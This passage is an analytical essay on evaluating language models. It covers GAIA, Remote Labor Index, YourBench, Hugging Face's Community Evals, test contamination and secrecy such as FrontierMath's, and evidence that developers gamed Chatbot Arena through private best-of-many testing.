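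Each question has one short answer, and the software gives credit only for a match, allowing for small differences in format. This makes scoring easy and objective, and lucky guesses much less likely than on a multiple-choice test. But an assistant that gets nine steps right and fails the tenth scores the same as one that never started. The questions also leave out actions such as booking a meeting or posting a comment, because the researchers didn't want to spam real websites.

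People answered 92% of the questions correctly, and GPT-4 with plug-ins answered 15%. Models were beating people on professional exams at the time, so this was good evidence that exam scores were a poor guide to everyday competence.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists the cost of each run alongside its score. By October 2025 its best result, on 165 of the questions, was 64.8%, from Claude Opus 4 at a cost of $666. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got one fewer question right, scoring 64.2%, and cost $122. The software around the model also affects the results. Inside another program, and without the high reasoning setting, Claude Opus 4 scored 57.6% and cost $1,686.

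GAIA's hardest questions took people about 17 minutes. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents on much longer tasks, using 240 freelance projects in areas such as architecture, game development and data analysis. Half of the projects had taken a professional more than 11.5 hours. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files, and trained evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The agent succeeds if a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equally good.

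The researchers first tried detailed marking schemes, but found that work could meet every item and still fall below professional standards. Human judgment costs more than GAIA's automatic matching, but it can assess a building design or an animation. It also fits Fourrier's view that paid experts with clear criteria are a really good way to evaluate models. The evaluators agreed with each other more than 94% of the time, though high agreement is easy to reach when nearly every project fails.

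In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or about six. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, published in November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The margin of error on a test of this size is about 6 points, so chance can't explain the rise or Fable's lead. These scores don't apply to remote work as a whole, because the researchers left out projects that required contact with the client and work that was hard to assess on their platform, such as back-end programming.

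### Building a test from one's own documents

Few users can hire evaluators for weeks, and many work on subjects that no leaderboard covers. The free tool YourBench turns a user's own documents into a test. Hugging Face lists the paper that introduced it, *YourBench* (2025), among Fourrier's publications.

The software divides the documents into sections and writes a summary of the whole. Several language models then read each section with the summary and write questions and answers, quoting the passages that support each answer. The software checks the quotations against the source, scores each question from 0 to 1 on how closely its quotations match, and discards questions that score 0.85 or below. It then removes near-duplicates and gives more weight to points that several questions covered.

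The quotation check catches invented evidence, but a real quotation can still fail to support the answer. The researchers therefore had 20 people assess about 2,000 of the questions. About 85% were clear and answerable from the source, and the rest are a reason to read the test through before relying on it. Models that wrote the most reliable questions tended to write less varied ones.

As a further check, the researchers used a few Wikipedia pages per subject to recreate seven parts of MMLU, for less than $15 in total. The new questions were harder, but eight models ranked in the same order on them as on the originals. This is encouraging, but the models differed greatly in strength, which made them easy to rank. It is harder to choose between the three or four similar models on Fourrier's shortlist.

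To score free-text answers, YourBench recommends a panel of judge models that compare two answers at a time, swapping their order to cancel out any preference for the first. This is close to the limited use of judges Fourrier said she could accept. Users can avoid judges by asking for multiple-choice questions.

### Community Evals

After retiring its general leaderboard, Hugging Face launched Community Evals in February 2026 to collect scores without running all the tests itself. It began with a shortlist of four benchmarks. Each benchmark's page has instructions for running the test and a table of results. Anyone can submit a score for any model by proposing a change to the model's page, with a link to a source such as a paper or a log of the run. The score appears immediately on the model's page and in the benchmark's table, labelled as a community score. A "verified" badge marks results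 that others can reproduce. Hugging Face's *Accessing Benchmark Leaderboard Data* explains how to download the rankings, so users can build a table from only the tests they care about.

Hugging Face acknowledges that this won't stop benchmarks from becoming saturated or developers from training on the test questions, and that high scores still won't guarantee good performance in real use. It says the benefit is that everyone can see who tested what, when and how.

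Community Evals also lacks two strengths of the old leaderboard. Hugging Face used to evaluate amateurs' models for free, but now someone else has to run the tests and pay for them. It also used to publish whatever score a model got, whereas developers can now close a submission and hide the result. The site keeps a history of changes, but users comparing models in the table won't see a bad score that a developer has hidden.

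## Should the tests and the models tested be open or closed?

"Open" can describe a model's weights, a test's questions and answers, or the code and outputs of an evaluation. Fourrier wants the code and outputs to be public, and her leaderboard accepted only models with public weights. But she is willing to keep test answers secret.

### Open and closed models

Hugging Face's *FAQ* gives two practical reasons for leaving closed models off the Open LLM Leaderboard. Their owners can change them unpredictably, and the team couldn't run them on its own cluster under the same conditions as other models. When a user asked for them in *Inclusion of non open LLMs for straightforward comparison*, the team repeated these reasons and added a philosophical one, that "openness is cool".

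If a company adjusts the model behind its service, a score from March may not describe the model people use in June. Hugging Face therefore warns users not to assume that an old score for a closed model still holds. Each entry on the leaderboard identified the exact version of the files tested, so anyone could download that version and test it again, though the score might differ slightly on different hardware.

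Closed models can also disappear. The European Open Source AI Index notes that whenever a company retires one, as happened recently with Claude Opus 3, researchers who used it in evaluations call for it to stay available so that others can reproduce their work.

Another obstacle, as Hugging Face points out, is that most services don't return the probabilities a model gives to possible answers. The leaderboard used those probabilities to score multiple-choice tests. A closed model would have had to write out its answers instead, so its score wouldn't have been comparable. This objection doesn't apply to MATH or IFEval, where every model wrote out its answers.

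Leaving closed models out of the leaderboard meant that a company paying for GPT-4 couldn't tell from the table whether a free model would be good enough. In *Please add the best closed source model at the top for comparison*, rfernand wanted to see GPT-4's average score above those of the open models. Fourrier closed the request, saying that the leaderboard was for open models.

The team could have listed closed models separately, with the date of each test and a warning. Some companies offer dated versions of their models, which reduces the problem of unannounced changes, although users have to trust that a version stays the same. Fourrier herself uses closed models' scores for comparison. In her 2025 talk, she said the top score on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, was about 2%, or 25% if OpenAI's closed model o3 was included. A difference that large is informative even if nobody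 can reproduce the exact figures.

### Public and private tests

Hugging Face advises evaluators to assume that any test on the public internet is contaminated or will be, meaning that its questions end up in training data. Keeping a test private reduces this risk, but then outsiders can't check the questions for mistakes. Most of the defences in the table come from Hugging Face's guidebook, and each has a weakness.

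| Defence | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Canary string | The test's makers add a unique string of characters, which developers can search for in their training data | Developers have to look for it |
| Gated or encrypted files | Web crawlers can't easily read the questions | People can still get them and pass them on |
| Renewed questions | The makers replace the questions regularly, or generate new ones from rules | New questions cost money, and rules work mainly for mathematics, logic and code |
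| Withheld answers | The makers publish the questions but keep the answers | Developers can pay people to work out the answers |

GPQA, the PhD-level science test, is gated, but anyone with a Hugging Face account can get the answers by accepting the conditions. Fourrier told Latent Space that the gate is mostly there to keep out bots. She expected the test to become contaminated anyway, and by late 2025 Hugging Face reported that contamination had started in GPQA's most popular subset.

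Renewing the questions also helps detect contamination. AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, has new problems of similar difficulty every year. If a model does much better on last year's problems than on this year's, it was probably trained on the old ones. Evaluators can also check whether a model assigns suspiciously high probability to the text of a test, or does worse when they alter the questions, but no method is foolproof.

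GAIA, the test of AI assistants that Fourrier helped to create, has public questions and a set of private answers. She told Latent Space that institutions from certain countries had asked for these answers, promising to use them only internally and saying they would help with safety. The team refused ("have you heard of what a test set is?"). This was sensible even if the requests were honest, since the team couldn't have controlled what happened to the answers after sharing them.

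Withholding the answers gives only limited protection. Even if every question took as long as GAIA's hardest, one person could answer the whole test in less than four working weeks. Secrecy has also made results harder to compare. According to Hugging Face, some people report scores on the part of GAIA with public answers, while others use judge models to evaluate against the private part.

The case of FrontierMath was more serious. Mathematicians wrote its problems for the research group Epoch AI, and a typical one takes a specialist several hours to solve. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's funding of the test came to light after the company unveiled o3's score, and that some of the contributing mathematicians hadn't known about it. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access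 to the problems and solutions except for a holdout set.

Hugging Face calls this access "such a shame", and Fourrier is right to speak of "possible contamination" of OpenAI's models in her talk. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI wrote in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that the company had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. A verbal promise is weak protection, and this one wouldn't stop a company from using the problems to choose between versions of a model. But access isn't evidence of cheating, and comparing o3's scores on the holdout set with its scores on the other problems would be much more informative.

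Besiroglu also argued for private tests, because AI companies benefit greatly from uncontaminated ones. A company that trains on a test can no longer use it to tell whether its models are improving. Private tests make particular sense when the questions are expensive to replace, as FrontierMath's are. Epoch AI has published only 12 of the 338 problems and normally reports scores on the rest.

In June 2026, however, Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems. Outside researchers had found the mistakes in MMLU because its questions were public. Few people could have checked FrontierMath's problems because they are so hard, but secrecy probably helped the errors go unnoticed. For a test like this, the best arrangement is probably for an independent group to keep the questions, let outside experts review them, and give no access to the companies whose models it tests.

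### Benchmarks, arenas and judge models

Fourrier prefers benchmarks to arenas and arenas to models used as judges, mainly because other people can repeat a benchmark. Her team published the leaderboard's results and a detailed breakdown for each model, with examples from the tests. It also kept a public record of who submitted each model. If users flagged a model as suspicious, its developer could reply in public.

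An arena ranks models by users' votes. On the best-known one, Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a user types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site converts the votes into scores on a scale like the one used in chess:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) / 400))

A model that is 100 points ahead should therefore win about 64% of the votes, leaving out ties.

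Fourrier objects that the crowd has no clear question to answer. She told Latent Space that averaging many guesses works well for quantities such as the weight of a pig, but not for deciding what makes a good answer. She cited research by Anthropic showing that people tend to prefer models that agree with them. In another study, by Cohere and the University of Edinburgh, people often preferred an assertive false answer to a less confident correct one. She also understood that most of the voters were American men. Nobody can repeat the experiment with the same users and questions.

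This is a good argument against using votes to measure factual accuracy, but a weaker one against using them for poetry or conversation, where people's preferences are part of what a developer wants to know. Fourrier accepts that a multiple-choice test can't show how well a model writes poetry. She calls arenas very good sociological experiments, and she has no objection to crowds when the criteria are clear. In red teaming, for example, people try to make a model misbehave, and they can usually agree on whether it revealed private information. She also approves of paid experts because their criteria are clear.

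She is harsher about judge models, which favor answers from their own model family and tend to favor longer answers and the first answer presented. She also worries that developers who use judges to choose models will make them all sound alike. For those who insist on a judge, she recommends a small open one, such as Prometheus or JudgeLM, and rules out GPT-4 because its owner can change it.

By 2025 Hugging Face had softened Fourrier's advice to stop using judge models. The 2025 guidebook still says that the subtle bias they add outweighs their value, but it also explains in detail how to use them. Evaluators can correct for length, as well as using a panel and swapping the order of the answers, as YourBench does. They should first compare a judge's decisions with a reliable reference, such as human ratings, on about 50 examples. For choices between two answers, the guidebook suggests aiming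 for 80% to 95% agreement. It accepts "quick and dirty" judging when little depends on the result.

The guidebook is also less critical of arenas, saying one can hope that a huge number of votes will smooth out individual tastes. Fourrier had rightly rejected that argument in 2024. More votes reduce random error, but if most voters prefer confident answers, adding votes won't remove that bias. In her own talk in spring 2025, she still described this kind of evaluation as subjective, unreproducible and "easy to game".

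### How easy was the arena to game?

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 2 million Chatbot Arena votes, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They found that some developers had privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best score. To count these versions, they collected votes from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the unnamed models who had made them. They attributed 27 to Meta in the run-up to Llama 4's release, and 10 to Google. Models sometimes name the wrong maker, so the counts are approximate.

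According to the conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the developer with 27 versions then made one public, and it ranked second. Willison (2025) adds in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that the Llama 4 model that ranked high wasn't the one Meta released.

Picking the best of many scores produces a score that is too high, even if all the versions are equally good. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models scored between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points. With 27 identical copies and the same margin, luck would make the best score about 22 points too high on average.

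Arena replied that the two scores were within each other's margins of error, so the difference was noise. This is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who can choose among noisy scores will publish the highest. Arena estimates that testing 50 versions, with 3,000 votes, adds about 11 points, enough to win 51.6% of votes against an equally good model. That is compatible with the 22 points above, since more votes make each score more precise.

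The researchers' simulation is less convincing. In one place they report a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, and in another a gain of about 50 points from testing 20. Arena also correctly objects that the result depends on how much the researchers assumed the versions would differ.

Arena says the bias disappears as people vote on the published model. New votes correct for luck, but if a developer has picked the version that best suits voters' tastes, that version will keep its lead. Singh and colleagues also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, a gap slightly bigger than chance would usually produce. Whether the higher-scoring version was better depends on what the votes measure, which is what Fourrier originally questioned.

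Some developers also got far more data than others. A single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of a day's votes, while no model from the start-up Reka exceeded 3.3%. Arena says it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience. It also accused Singh and colleagues of undercounting open models, which by its figures made up 40.9% of the total. The disagreement is mostly about definitions, since Singh and colleagues give 29.7% for models with public weights and 8.9% for those they class as fully open source, or 38.6% together.

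Data from the arena is valuable because users repeat questions. About 7% of the questions from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January. To measure the benefit, the researchers fine-tuned three copies of a model on different mixtures of data and compared each with Llama 3.1 8B on 500 difficult questions from the arena.

| Share of training data from the arena | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B | Score on MMLU |
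|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5 |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4 |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9 |

The model improved a lot on arena questions but not on MMLU. Singh and colleagues see this as a sign of overfitting to the arena. It might also mean that the model got better at conversation, which MMLU doesn't test. GPT-4o, a closed judge model of the kind Fourrier warns against, chose the winner in each comparison, so Arena is right that the experiment doesn't show how much a model would gain from real voters.

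The researchers also had a stake in the result. Many of them worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised, and they began the study because the arena seemed to be showing one of Cohere's models too rarely. They disclose this and praise the organisers' work. Arena says it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. Some of these were part of the study, and Singh and colleagues say Cohere had never tested models privately before the study.

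Arena has since changed some of its rules. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* says that the score of a model tested before release now counts as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version. Arena also publishes its ranking code and a list of retired models. But developers can still test several versions privately, and only they receive the results. The rules also don't require the note Willison had asked for beside each top model, saying how many versions its developer had tried and how they scored.

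The study supports Fourrier's view that arenas are easy to game, but it didn't test her claim that voters reward agreement and assertiveness. Benchmarks can be gamed too. Reiter (2025), in *Even good leaderboards may not be useful, because they are gamed*, suspects that OpenAI revised SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software faults, in a way that favoured its own models, though he offers no proof of that motive. He also reports that Alejandro Cuadron ran the revised test on OpenAI's o1 and got a much lower score than the company had reported. Cuadron could do this because the test was public, even though the model was closed. To find the hidden versions on Chatbot Arena, Singh and colleagues had to collect data from the site for months and ask the models who had made them.
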